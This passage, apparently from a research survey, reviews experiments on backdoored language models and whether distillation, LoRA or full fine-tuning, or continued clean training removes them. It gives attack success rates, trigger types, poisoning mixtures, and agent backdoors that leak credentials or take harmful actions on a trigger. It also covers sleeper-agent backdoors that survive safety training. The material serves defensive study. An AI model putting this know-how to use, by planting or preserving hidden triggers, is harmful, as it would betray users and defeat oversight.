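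The student's loss has three parts: cross-entropy on the correct labels, a penalty for output probabilities that differ from the teacher's, and a penalty for differences between the two models' final internal representations. An extra layer on the teacher makes the representations the same size. The next table shows each part's contribution when the task was judging film reviews and the trigger was a complete sentence.

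| Training with LoRA | ASR, Llama 3 | ASR, Vicuna | ASR, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.9% | 90.2% | 83.1% |
| Labels and teacher's outputs | 84.3% | 91.2% | 68.5% |
| Labels and teacher's representations | 5.4% | 5.8% | 32.6% |
| All three | 9.1% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

Matching the teacher's representations produced most of the effect. Matching its outputs added little, probably because they are nearly the same as the labels on clean reviews. Clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 97%.

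The method also worked on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. With a rare string of letters as the trigger, LoRA alone left an ASR above 94% at every size, and distillation brought it below 10%. The method was less reliable when the task was to sort news articles into four topics. With a sentence structure as the trigger, distillation left an ASR of 37.6% for Llama 3 and 46.8% for Vicuna. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tasks with several classes make backdoors harder to unlearn.

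### When the backdoor passes to the student

Distillation can also spread a backdoor from a poisoned teacher to a clean student. Whether this happens depends on the inputs and on how much of the teacher's behaviour the student copies. Yan and colleagues found that ordinary distillation on synthetic images, without their patch penalty, passed on backdoors with an average attack success rate of 50% and a maximum of 98%. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023) suggests that this happens because synthetic images can accidentally activate a teacher's backdoor, whereas ordinary clean images do not.

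Distillation of language models usually uses real prompts, and most ordinary backdoors then don't pass to the student. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models into clean students, which learned to match the teachers' probabilities for each next word. The teachers' ASRs ranged from 10% to 93%, but no student's exceeded 6%. The triggers hardly ever occurred in the training prompts, so the students had little chance to learn them. However, an attacker who anticipated the distillation data could design a backdoor that passed to students with an ASR of up to about 60%.

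*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of copying the same teacher. The teachers refused almost every request that contained a trigger. Students trained on text the teacher generated refused 1.7% of triggered requests, slightly below the 2.2% rate for models with no exposure to the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's word probabilities refused 20.5% on average and 85.5% in the worst case.

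Bayes' rule would predict the first result, since a backdoored teacher writes much the same text as a clean one when the trigger is absent. A teacher's probabilities contain more information than the single word it outputs, and they may differ slightly between backdoored and clean teachers even on clean prompts. Text alone can still transfer other traits. Teachers trained on a set of hard science questions improved their students' scores by about three points on average, even when the students saw only number sequences.

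Mansurov and colleagues would have missed the transfer if they had relied on the usual ASR for this attack, which counts a response only if it contains the attacker's refusal sentence word for word. Every student scored 0% on that measure, because those that had inherited the backdoor refused in different words.

A student can acquire a backdoor during distillation even when its teacher is clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) added altered images containing a trigger to the distillation data, chosen because a clean teacher already misclassified them as the attacker's target class. The student learned to associate the trigger with that class.

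## Fine-tuning backdoored BERT-size language models on a new task

People who download a text encoder such as BERT nearly always fine-tune it for their own task. An attacker can exploit this by publishing the weights of a BERT model trained on reviews, some of which contain a rare string such as "cf" and are labelled "positive" regardless of content. A user downloads the weights, adds a small classifier and trains the whole network on her own labelled sentences, which rarely contain "cf". She is unknowingly fine-tuning a backdoored network on clean data.

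Sha and colleagues' image encoders were in a similar position, and one epoch of training the whole network removed most of their backdoor. But backdoors in text encoders often survive fine-tuning with the usual settings.

### Rare words as triggers

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) backdoored the base version of BERT (110 million weights) with the triggers "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". The user's task was to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), detect toxic posts or detect spam. Their "label flip rate" is the attack success rate (ASR) measured only on inputs outside the target class.

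An attacker may not have the user's data, so Kurita and colleagues poisoned BERT either on SST-2 itself or on other reviews, from IMDb, Yelp or Amazon. They then fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean SST-2 sentences, with either a gentle setting (learning rate 0.00002, batch size 32) or a harsher one (learning rate 0.00005, batch size 8). The table gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets. Kurita and colleagues designed the "durable" backdoors to survive fine-tuning.

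| Data used for poisoning | Ordinary, gentle | Ordinary, harsher | Durable, gentle | Durable, harsher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no backdoor) | 4.2% (92.9%) | 6.3% (90.9%) | – | – |
| SST-2 | 100% (91.5%) | 39.5% (89.5%) | 100% (92.3%) | 63.1% (90.7%) |
| IMDb | 14.5% (83.1%) | 10.3% (76.6%) | 100% (92.2%) | 52.8% (90.1%) |
| Yelp | 100% (90.8%) | 25.5% (87.0%) | 100% (92.3%) | 50.0% (91.4%) |
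| Amazon | 100% (91.4%) | 14.7% (82.3%) | 100% (92.4%) | 55.8% (91.6%) |

Gentle fine-tuning left the ordinary backdoor fully working in three of four cases. The exception was the network poisoned on IMDb, whose clean accuracy was almost ten points below that of a network with no backdoor. Poisoning had probably damaged this network, so its low attack success rate may be weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning. The harsher setting weakened every backdoor, though even the weakest stayed about four points above the baseline.

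The harsher setting combines a higher learning rate with smaller batches, which give four times as many steps per epoch. Kurita and colleagues also tested each change separately on the durable backdoor planted with SST-2. The higher learning rate alone cut its ASR to 65.0%, while the smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%, so step size seems to matter more than the number of steps. Poisoning BERT at the higher learning rate as well did not make the backdoor clearly more durable, so the cause is not a mismatch between the attacker's learning rate and the user's.

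Kurita and colleagues suggest fine-tuning at a learning rate just below the point where training breaks down. In their tests on XLNet, another encoder, the harsher setting erased ordinary backdoors, bringing them to between 11.0% and 13.6%, compared with a baseline of 12.9%. But it also cut the accuracy of an XLNet with no backdoor from 93.9% to 85.4%.

On toxic posts, ordinary backdoors kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 50% to 57% under the harsher setting, against a baseline of 13.9%. On spam, the ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 97.1% after gentle fine-tuning, but this may not mean the backdoor survived. The network's macro F1, which averages performance on spam and legitimate mail, was 41%, compared with 99% for a clean network, and a filter that lets nearly everything through would produce both the high ASR and the low F1 without any trigger.

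More recently, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, that an ordinary backdoor in a generative language model can largely survive clean training on SST-2. The ASR fell only from 100% to 70%.

### The trigger's embedding

BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table. The table gives every token a vector of 768 numbers, called its embedding, and the network's 12 layers work on these vectors. If a batch does not contain token t, the loss on that batch does not depend on its embedding e_t, so

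∂L/∂e_t = 0

and the gradient step leaves the embedding as the attacker set it. Kurita and colleagues chose rare words partly for this reason. Weight decay would still shrink the embedding slightly, but adding a little of it left the durable backdoor's ASR at 100%. The argument is weaker for a rare word that BERT splits into common pieces, because other words containing those pieces can change their embeddings.

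Fine-tuning can still change the layers around the untouched weights, as it can with dormant neurons in image classifiers. If the later layers stop responding to the embedding, the backdoor no longer works, even if the embedding itself is intact.

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, tested which part of BERT holds the backdoor. Their attack ties the trigger to a fixed output vector of the encoder instead of a label, so it can work on whatever task the user adds. They swapped the embedding tables of a backdoored BERT and a clean one. The backdoored layers still produced the attacker's vector with clean embeddings, and the clean layers behaved normally with backdoored embeddings, so the backdoor in this attack is in the layers.

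The backdoor does not seem to be in idle neurons, however. When Shen and colleagues pruned the least active neurons, most triggers stayed as effective until 30% of the neurons were gone. By then clean accuracy had fallen from 98.35% to 89.45%.

Shen and colleagues also found that a trigger need not be rare to keep working after fine-tuning. They report the smallest number of copies of the trigger that changes the network's answer, rather than the ASR, so a higher number means a weaker backdoor. After they fine-tuned on 8,000 Amazon reviews in which "the" occurs 40,124 times, an average of 1.72 added copies of "the" were enough. The word "useful", which occurs 128 times, needed 3.46 copies, while "great" needed 8.4 and "bad" needed 14.8. They suggest that a network learning to judge sentiment has to change how it treats "great" and "bad", but not how it treats "the".

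This result may be weaker evidence than it appears against the view that common triggers are easily overwritten. A review contains "the" about five times on average, but the backdoored network classifies ordinary reviews correctly and gives the attacker's output only when "the" is unusually frequent. Few clean reviews would use the word that often, so fine-tuning on them may provide few examples that contradict the backdoor.

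### Backdoors in upper and lower layers

Fine-tuning changes the last layers of an encoder, which adapt to the task, more than the first layers, which mostly handle general features of text. An ordinary backdoor is trained through the network's final output, so Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, argue that it is mainly in the upper layers, where fine-tuning erases it. For comparison, they planted backdoors that every layer of BERT responds to.

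They then fine-tuned both kinds of backdoored model on clean SST-2 sentences at a learning rate of 0.0001. The ordinary backdoor's ASR was 12.0%, close to the baseline of 8.9%, while the backdoor planted at every depth still had an ASR of 56.5%. Clean accuracy was 90.4% and 89.5%, respectively. When the attacker had used IMDb reviews, the ASRs were 14.4% and 51.0%. Both kinds of backdoor worked well at a learning rate of 0.00002, but the ordinary one's ASR fell below 50% at 0.00007.

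To see where the backdoor had weakened, Li, Song and colleagues classified sentences from each layer's output separately. In the network poisoned at every depth, classifications from the first layers still matched the attacker's chosen label after fine-tuning, and the backdoor weakened only in the last few layers. They also examined a network with one of Kurita and colleagues' more durable backdoors. Replacing the trigger with an arbitrary unused token hardly changed the sentence's representation in the lower layers, so that backdoor must act in higher layers.

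These measurements fit the explanation, but they do not isolate the effect of depth. A backdoor planted in every layer is also present in more places, and that alone could make it harder to remove. In some tests, depth also made little difference. On the spam dataset Lingspam, the ordinary backdoor kept an ASR of 82.1%, and the one planted at every depth kept 81.2%.

The length of the text also affects the measured ASR. BERT models poisoned on SST-2 and fine-tuned on IMDb had an ASR of 11.0% with the ordinary backdoor and 15.0% with the other. IMDb reviews average about 230 words, so one trigger may be too little to change the prediction. With ten triggers per review, the rates rose to 37.0% and 55.7%. Ten odd strings might also affect a clean network's output, but a test with a single trigger can miss part of a surviving backdoor. Yan and colleagues saw the same effect with repeated patches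 on images.

### New examples and repeated ones

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT containing nine backdoor triggers on between 1,000 and 512,000 clean Amazon reviews. Most triggers kept their strength on the smaller sets and began to weaken at 128,000 reviews. At that size, two of them, the word "serendipity" and an emoticon, had lost most of their effect. At 512,000 reviews, the attack no longer worked.

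Repeating the same data had much less effect. Over 25 epochs, the number of trigger copies needed to change an answer rose a little at first, then levelled off for most triggers. If this run used the 8,000 reviews that were standard in the study, it processed 200,000 reviews, more than a single pass through the set of 128,000, so the number of steps would not explain the difference. Shen and colleagues' explanation is that the network soon fits a small dataset and stops changing, while new examples keep moving its weights.

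In a Bayesian learner, extra reviews would weaken the backdoor only if some of them were evidence against it. Half a million reviews probably include "serendipity" a few times with correct labels, so the network may have been trained on real counterexamples to that trigger. This explanation is less likely for the emoticon.

Few users have enough data to benefit from this. Most of the classification datasets that Shen and colleagues found on Hugging Face, a public repository of models and data, contain fewer than 100,000 examples.

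### Training only a few parameters

Fine-tuning every weight takes a lot of memory, so many users train only a small number of parameters. LoRA, for example, freezes the original weights and trains a correction to them. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning v1 also freeze the network, and train a few artificial word vectors that are added to the input. P-tuning v2 adds such vectors at every layer, so it has more parameters to train.

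*Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a related encoder. The researchers poisoned the models with IMDb reviews and then fine-tuned them on clean SST-2 sentences. The trigger was the string "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" or a particular sentence structure. Every backdoor had an ASR above 95% before the clean fine-tuning, and the table gives the ASR afterward.

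| Model and trigger | All weights | LoRA | Prompt-tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare string | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| BERT, structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| RoBERTa, rare string | 13.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.96% | 43.8% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 66.3% |
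| RoBERTa, structure | 58.5% | 71.1% | 80.6% | 72.7% | 66.4% |

Full fine-tuning left the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in every row, and clean accuracy stayed between 89% and 96%. On RoBERTa, P-tuning v2 removed more of each backdoor than v1 did, which Zhao, Gan and colleagues attribute to v2's extra parameters. Full fine-tuning on the same clean sentences nearly disabled two of RoBERTa's backdoors but left BERT's mostly working.

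They also tested a task quite unlike the attacker's by poisoning the models on sentiment and then fine-tuning them on CoLA, a dataset for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Full fine-tuning left an ASR of 98% to 100% for the rare string and the inserted sentence. These figures may not show that the backdoor survived, because the attacker's target label means "ungrammatical" in CoLA, and inserting "mn" does make a sentence ungrammatical. A model with no backdoor might often give the same answer, and the study reports no baseline. The structure trigger, which rewrites the sentence instead of inserting something into it, had an ASR of only 24% on BERT and 30% on RoBERTa.

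Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that LoRA performs poorly because its correction is too weak and poorly aimed. The usual explanation is LoRA's low rank, which lets the correction change a weight matrix in only a few directions. They analyse a single linear layer with weights W + sΔ, where W is the backdoored matrix, Δ is the correction and s is a scaling factor. The largest singular value of a matrix, written σ, is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input.

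On a triggered input, W favours the attacker's label over the correct one by an amount proportional to ρ_W σ_W. The correction favours the correct label by at least ρ_Δ σ_Δ, on the same scale. Each ρ is a fraction that measures how well the matrix is aligned with that choice, and ρ_Δ is lower if the correction itself responds to the trigger. The correct label is certain to win if

s > (ρ_W / ρ_Δ) × (σ_W / σ_Δ)

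As an invented example, suppose the correction and the original weights are equally well aligned, but the correction is a twentieth as strong. The correction must then be scaled up more than twentyfold to guarantee the correct answer. This condition does not depend on the rank.

Luong and Chen found that the correction's largest singular value was far below that of the original weights in every layer of the BERT and RoBERTa models they measured. They think this is partly because the backdoored network can already do much of the user's task. A BERT poisoned on film reviews classified 86% of customer reviews correctly before any fine-tuning, which left LoRA little to learn. Their method makes the correction learn more of the task, steers it away from the main directions of the original weights and scales it up after training. It substantially reduced the ASR and kept clean accuracy high. The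 condition is only a guide, because a real encoder has many layers and is not linear, but the improvement suggests that low rank is not the main obstacle to removing the backdoor.

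## Continued clean training of generative language models up to 13 billion parameters

A generative language model can perform a new task without retraining if the user describes the task in a prompt, often with a few worked examples. People who download such a model may therefore never give it the clean fine-tuning that a BERT-size encoder usually gets, which can incidentally remove a backdoor. If they do train it further, the clean data can be almost anything, from novels to programming answers. Such training has erased some backdoors completely, weakened others slowly and left a few unchanged.

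### Five hundred steps of ordinary text

In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in three open models: two versions of GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The trigger was one randomly chosen token, placed anywhere in the input. In the film-review task (SST-2), a review containing that token should make the model answer "negative", however the user words the prompt.

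They inserted each backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean and triggered examples written out as prompts. The training minimised

−E[log p(y|x)] + λ‖θ − θ₀‖

Here p(y|x) is the probability of the desired answer y after the prompt x, E is an average over examples, θ is the model's weights and θ₀ is their pre-trained values. The second term penalises distance from the pre-trained weights. Kandpal and colleagues added it to preserve the model's other abilities, and found that it also helped the backdoor work with prompts the attacker had not used.

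The backdoors varied widely in strength. On film reviews, the attack success rate was 48%, 99% and 100% for the three models, from smallest to largest. On a task with 14 topics, it was 2%, 9% and 81%, so the two smaller models hardly had a backdoor to remove.

The removal figures are for the film-review backdoor in GPT-Neo-2.7B. Kandpal and colleagues trained the model to predict the next token of ordinary text, using a different collection of text in each run.

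| GPT-Neo-2.7B | ASR | Clean accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no backdoor | 6% | 83% |
| Backdoored | 97% | 93% |
| After training on BooksCorpus (e-books) | 6% | 87% |
| After training on OpenWebText (web pages) | 13% | 86% |
| After training on Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia) | 37% | 73% |

Training on BooksCorpus erased the backdoor, and training on OpenWebText nearly did. About 500 steps were enough, compared with the 400,000 of the original pretraining. The Wikitext result is harder to interpret because the ASR here is the share of positive reviews containing the trigger that the model labels negative, and a model with 73% accuracy mislabels many positive reviews even without the trigger. Some of the 37% may therefore be ordinary error. The study lacks the right baseline, which would be a pre-trained model given the same Wikipedia training.

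Clean training also erased some of what the model had usefully learned from the poisoned data. That data included correctly labelled film reviews, which had raised clean accuracy from 83% to 93%. Training on e-books then lowered it to 87%.

The distance penalty may have made this easier, because it kept the backdoored weights close to weights that already fitted ordinary text well. Inserting the backdoor also lowered the model's score for translating German into English from about 24.3 to 21.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. If the backdoored model had become slightly worse at predicting text in general, further training on text would tend to reverse the changes responsible. The Bayesian prediction assumes that the backdoored and clean hypotheses fit the clean data equally well, and here they may not have. Kandpal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

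Removing the backdoor took about 500 steps, no matter how long the attacker had spent training it into the model. This result does not contradict the Bayesian account if the longer insertion runs only repeated the same poisoned examples, because repeats give a Bayesian learner no new evidence.

### Slow decay when pretraining continues

The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia-6.9B was much more durable. The model's training data and intermediate checkpoints are public, so the team could resume pretraining halfway through, at batch 71,000 of 143,000. They mixed in documents that switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Once the ASR had reached almost 100%, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens at 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens per step.

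The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how the attacker had mixed the poison into the training data. The mixtures differed in how often a poisoned batch appeared and in the share of poisoned passages within it. All three backdoors tested worked almost perfectly at the start. One weakened faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. A single number therefore can't describe a backdoor's durability, and the initial ASR is a poor predictor of it. Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion from these three cases about which mixtures produce the longest-lasting backdoors.

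In another run they inserted the backdoor near the end of pretraining with only five batches, all of them poisoned, and completed the remaining 995 steps on clean text. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps:

ASR(t) ≈ a − b ln t

Under this rule, going from 10 steps of clean training to 100 removes as much of the backdoor as going from 100 to 1,000. Each additional step therefore has less effect, and the backdoor still worked some of the time at the end of the run.

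Clean training improved the trigger's precision much faster. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. These false alarms soon almost disappeared, while the real trigger kept working. This may be because ordinary text contains many unusual phrases followed by more English. Training on it would penalize switching to German after odd phrases in general, but not after the exact trigger.

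Much less training erased the German backdoor when the examples involved German. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, at a learning rate of 0.00001. After 250 steps of eight examples each, the ASR had fallen almost to zero. None of the questions contained the trigger, so they do not strictly contradict the rule "switch to German after the trigger", but they do train the model to answer in English where it would otherwise use German. If the backdoor relies on the same parts of the network that normally produce German answers, this training could disable it.

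The same treatment was less effective on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could be fine-tuned only through OpenAI's service. Fine-tuning on a hundred of these examples brought the attack success rate below 30% but not to zero.

Whether a backdoor survives may depend on what it does in other cases too. Souly and colleagues cite experiments by Yiming Zhang and others on models of up to 7 billion parameters, which were pretrained on data that included poison and then given ordinary training as assistants. Backdoors that produced gibberish survived that later training, while most of those that made the model comply with harmful requests did not.

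### Twenty batches without effect

The clearest case of clean training failing to remove a backdoor comes from a control experiment in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026). Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B eight backdoors at once, each triggered by three unusual words. Two switched the language to French or German, two changed the mood of the text, two made the model write a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and two changed the text to capitals or lower case. They inserted the backdoors in 50 steps, with each trigger appearing in 1% of the passages.

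The control run continued for 20 steps on clean web text at a learning rate of 0.00003. Each batch contained 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, so the model processed about 84 million tokens in total. The attack success rates did not change.

Bouger and colleagues compared continued clean training with runs in which they changed only 1% of the passages, inserting one of the triggers but keeping the original, normal continuation. The model saw about 205 of these altered passages over 20 steps, which was enough to suppress that trigger's backdoor. More than 20,000 clean passages had failed to suppress it, a difference that a Bayesian would expect.

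The null result in Llama is limited evidence because it comes from only 20 training steps, and Pythia's clean training covered more than 40 times as many tokens. But if logarithmic decay held from the first step, the first 20 steps would produce about 43% of the fall seen after 995 steps, and some change should have been visible in Llama. The clean data may explain the difference. Bouger and colleagues took it from FineWeb-Edu, the same collection they used for the insertion text, 92% of which was also clean. The backdoored model had just trained on such text and probably had little left to learn from it. Its scores on three standard benchmarks moved by at most 0.2 points during the control run.

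### Training on a different trigger

Counterexamples to one trigger can also disable another. When Bouger and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the German trigger, the French trigger also stopped working. Training against either of the triggers that changed the case of letters disabled the French trigger too, but training against the "BOB" trigger barely affected it. In Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted French and German triggers during its original pretraining, removing either trigger removed the other.

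All the triggers were strings of three odd words, so the model may have learned to ignore such strings in general. A Bayesian could learn that too, if its hypotheses included a general rule about odd strings. But the shared form is probably not the whole explanation. In one test, the trigger for positive text was a row of ten owl emojis instead of three words, and training against it still noticeably weakened the French backdoor.

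*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who deliberately adds a second backdoor to a model. The model was Qwen3-8B, set up as an agent that could send emails, delete files or transfer money. The original backdoor made it take a harmful action when it encountered a trigger, such as a certain city or language. The defender did not know this trigger and fine-tuned the agent to respond to one of her own.

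In 115 experiments, this step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Of the rest, 15 persisted fully, 10 persisted partly, and in 19 cases the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. These 44 cases fit a 56% erasure rate better if there were 100 runs rather than 115. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original action never persisted.

The defender then trained the agent to behave normally after her own trigger. In 35 of 40 such runs, the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5%. None of this is clean fine-tuning, because the data contain a trigger and, in the first step, an attack. The 56% figure shows how easily unrelated training can overwrite a backdoor, but it cannot be compared directly with results from clean training.

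### Fine-tuning on instructions and code

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, then erased this backdoor by training the model on harmless instructions. When all the poisoned examples came first, the attack success rate (ASR) fell almost to zero after 100,000 harmless examples, regardless of how many poisoned ones the model had seen. This took about 3,100 steps at a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00005. The later data contained no harmful requests, with or without the trigger.

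They also changed the order of the data but not the amounts. Spreading the poisoned examples evenly through the training gave the strongest backdoors. Placing at least 100 of them at the end worked about as well, but placing them at the beginning mostly failed. Unlike a Bayesian, a network is affected by the order of its data, and the learning rate changes how much. When the rate fell steadily during training, poisoned examples at the end failed too, because the last steps were too small to teach the model the backdoor.

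One result is not what simple forgetting would predict. Twenty poisoned examples at the start of training left part of a backdoor in place after the clean training, but 20 examples after the clean training did not produce one. The earlier clean training had made the backdoor harder to learn. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, though they suggest that clean training moves the weights to a region where learning the backdoor takes more examples.

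In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor that requires the model to reproduce a long string exactly. They used LoRA to fine-tune Gemini Nano, a 1.8-billion-parameter Google model, on 1,000 programming questions and answers. One-fifth of these were copies of a single request for encryption code, paired with an answer that contained a secret key chosen by the attacker. Anyone who knows the key could read whatever the code encrypts. With the larger LoRA corrections, the model could reproduce a random 100-character key exactly.

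After further LoRA training on harmless programming data, at a learning rate of 0.00002, the model no longer reproduced a single character of the key in any of the 20 combinations of key length and correction size. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For the 100-character key with the largest correction, the perplexity of the attacker's answer rose from 1.04 to about 1,090. The typical probability per token therefore fell from 96% to less than 0.1%, so the attacker's answer was no longer even a likely alternative.

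Two features of the experiment may have contributed to this result. The trigger was an ordinary request worded much like other programming questions, so the clean data probably contained many near-copies of it with honest answers. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues regard the backdoor as quite unlike the clean data. That is true of the answer, but less obviously true of the question. The test also checked only for the attacker's exact key, so a model that still wrote code with the attacker's insecure mode of encryption but a different key would count as repaired.

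*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) tested phrase triggers and simple defences on smaller models, from Google's instruction-following FLAN-T5 family. The task was again to judge sentiment. According to the paper, some of its findings should also hold for larger models, but it leaves testing this to future work.

### Coding agents at three sizes

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put the same backdoor into Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, then gave them all the same clean training. The models worked as agents that fix software bugs. When an agent read the trigger, the comment "# |TEST MODE|" in a piece of code, it would upload a file of passwords and other credentials to the attacker.

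Inserting the backdoors took 1,000 steps and brought the attack success rate to 100% at every model size. The clean training used 5,000 records of agents successfully completing tasks and ran for 3,000 steps with a batch size of eight, or nearly five passes through the data, at a learning rate of 0.00005. The attack success rate fell to 8% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% for the 30-billion-parameter model. None of the agents uploaded the file in 100 test cases without the trigger, so the remaining uploads were due to the backdoors, which were weaker but still present in all three models.

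Another 3,100 steps of training on the same records reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. Zhan and colleagues then continued training from a point near the end of that run. With the old records, the ASR stayed at 16% for another 800 steps, while with 4,871 new records it fell to 2% after 3,100 steps. The comparison isn't exact, because the run with new records was longer and those records came from failed attempts at the tasks. Shen and colleagues had likewise found that new reviews weakened a backdoor in BERT much more than repeated ones.

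Reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for solving tasks instead of showing it how, did not remove what was left of the backdoors. After 150 steps, the attack success rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. The learning rate was 0.0000005, a hundredth of the rate in the earlier clean training, which may be one reason so little changed.

### Is model size the cause?

The table collects the runs on clean data, in order of model size.

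| Source and model | How the backdoor got in | Clean data | Steps | Learning rate | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, Gemini Nano 1.8B | LoRA fine-tuning | Programming answers | Not given | 0.00002 | Whole 100-character key | No part of the key |
| Kandpal and colleagues, GPT-Neo-2.7B | Fine-tuning with distance penalty | E-books | About 500 | Not given | 97% | 6% |
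| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Full fine-tuning | Agent records | 3,000 | 0.00005 | 100% | 8% |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B | Poison in resumed pretraining | Pretraining text | 1,700 or more | As in pretraining | Almost 100% | Slow, partial fall |
| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Full fine-tuning | Agent records | 3,000 | 0.00005 | 100% | 20% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, poison first | Harmless instructions | About 3,100 | 0.00005 | Varied with amount of poison | Near 0% |
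| Bouger and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Poison in continued pretraining | Web text | 20 | 0.00003 | Near 100% for the French trigger | Unchanged |
| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder 30B | Full fine-tuning | Agent records | 3,000 | 0.00005 | 100% | 7% |

Leaving out the coding agents, the way the backdoor was inserted fits the results in the table at least as well as model size does. The two backdoors that clean training neither erased nor greatly weakened were both inserted through pretraining text, and the clean data that followed were more text of the same kind. In the other runs, the attacker used fine-tuning. Size also seems to matter, since clean training erased the backdoors at 1.8 and 2.7 billion parameters but only weakened the one at 6.9 billion and had no effect on one at 8 billion. However, Llama-3.1-8B appears twice with opposite results, and those two runs differ in nearly everything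 except size.

Zhan and colleagues' experiment controls for many more factors, and its results do not rise with size. With 100 test cases per model, the difference between 8% and 7% is not meaningful. The 7-billion model's 20% probably reflects a real difference between these particular models, but the choice of data had a larger effect. With an earlier division of the records into training and test sets, the ASR after clean training was 49% for the 3-billion model, rather than 8%, and 40% for the 7-billion model, which reversed the order of the two sizes.

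Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The 30-billion model belongs to a newer family than the other two and uses only about 3 billion of its weights for any one token. Inserting the backdoor also cut the number of benchmark tasks it could solve from 101 to 20 out of 300. The three backdoors also differed in initial strength, though each had an ASR of 100%. The loss on the attacker's command was about 0.00002 for the 7-billion model, 0.00005 for the 30-billion model and 0.00007 for the 3-billion model. The 7-billion model, which had the strongest backdoor, kept the most of it. This suggests that initial strength may matter more than size, although three models are too few to establish this.

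Differences in initial backdoor strength make it hard to tell whether larger models retain backdoors better. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of up to 4 billion parameters and then trained them to write shell commands. Larger models had a higher ASR both after pretraining and after the later training. Their higher final ASR could therefore reflect slower forgetting or just a backdoor that was learned better during pretraining. If the larger models also trained on more text, the fixed 0.1% share would have given them more poisoned documents.

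The effect of model size may also depend on how the attacker inserts the backdoor. Cui and colleagues found that backdoors inserted by editing the weights directly persisted more in larger models, though the method's attack success rate was only about 50%. The rare-string backdoor in Zhao, Wu and colleagues' text classifiers survived clean training with LoRA at every model size. Souly and colleagues report that, in a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and those with hidden chain-of-thought reasoning.

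Kandpal and colleagues found different evidence that size could matter. Without further training, they put the trigger into the prompt's worked examples and kept the correct labels. These counterexamples lowered the ASR substantially, but less in larger models. The researchers suggest that larger models rely more on their training and less on the prompt. That might make a backdoor in a larger model harder to override, but it is weak evidence of how fast gradient steps would erase it.

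There is little evidence at 13 billion parameters. *CROW* (2024) reports that less than four minutes of fine-tuning on 100 clean examples greatly reduced the attack success rate in models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. But its method adds a term to the loss that keeps the model's internal representations consistent from one layer to the next, so the result does not show what plain fine-tuning would do.

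Souly and colleagues report no separate clean phase for the 13-billion-parameter model that they poisoned with 250 documents. But those documents were spread through 260 billion tokens, with about a billion tokens of clean text between consecutive poisoned documents. For their 600-million-parameter model, trained on about 12 billion tokens, the gap was about 48 million tokens. Both backdoors ended up similarly effective. If both models had forgotten at the same rate per token, the larger model's backdoor should have been weaker, so that model either forgot less per token or learned more from each poisoned document.

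## Why gradient steps on clean data weaken a backdoor

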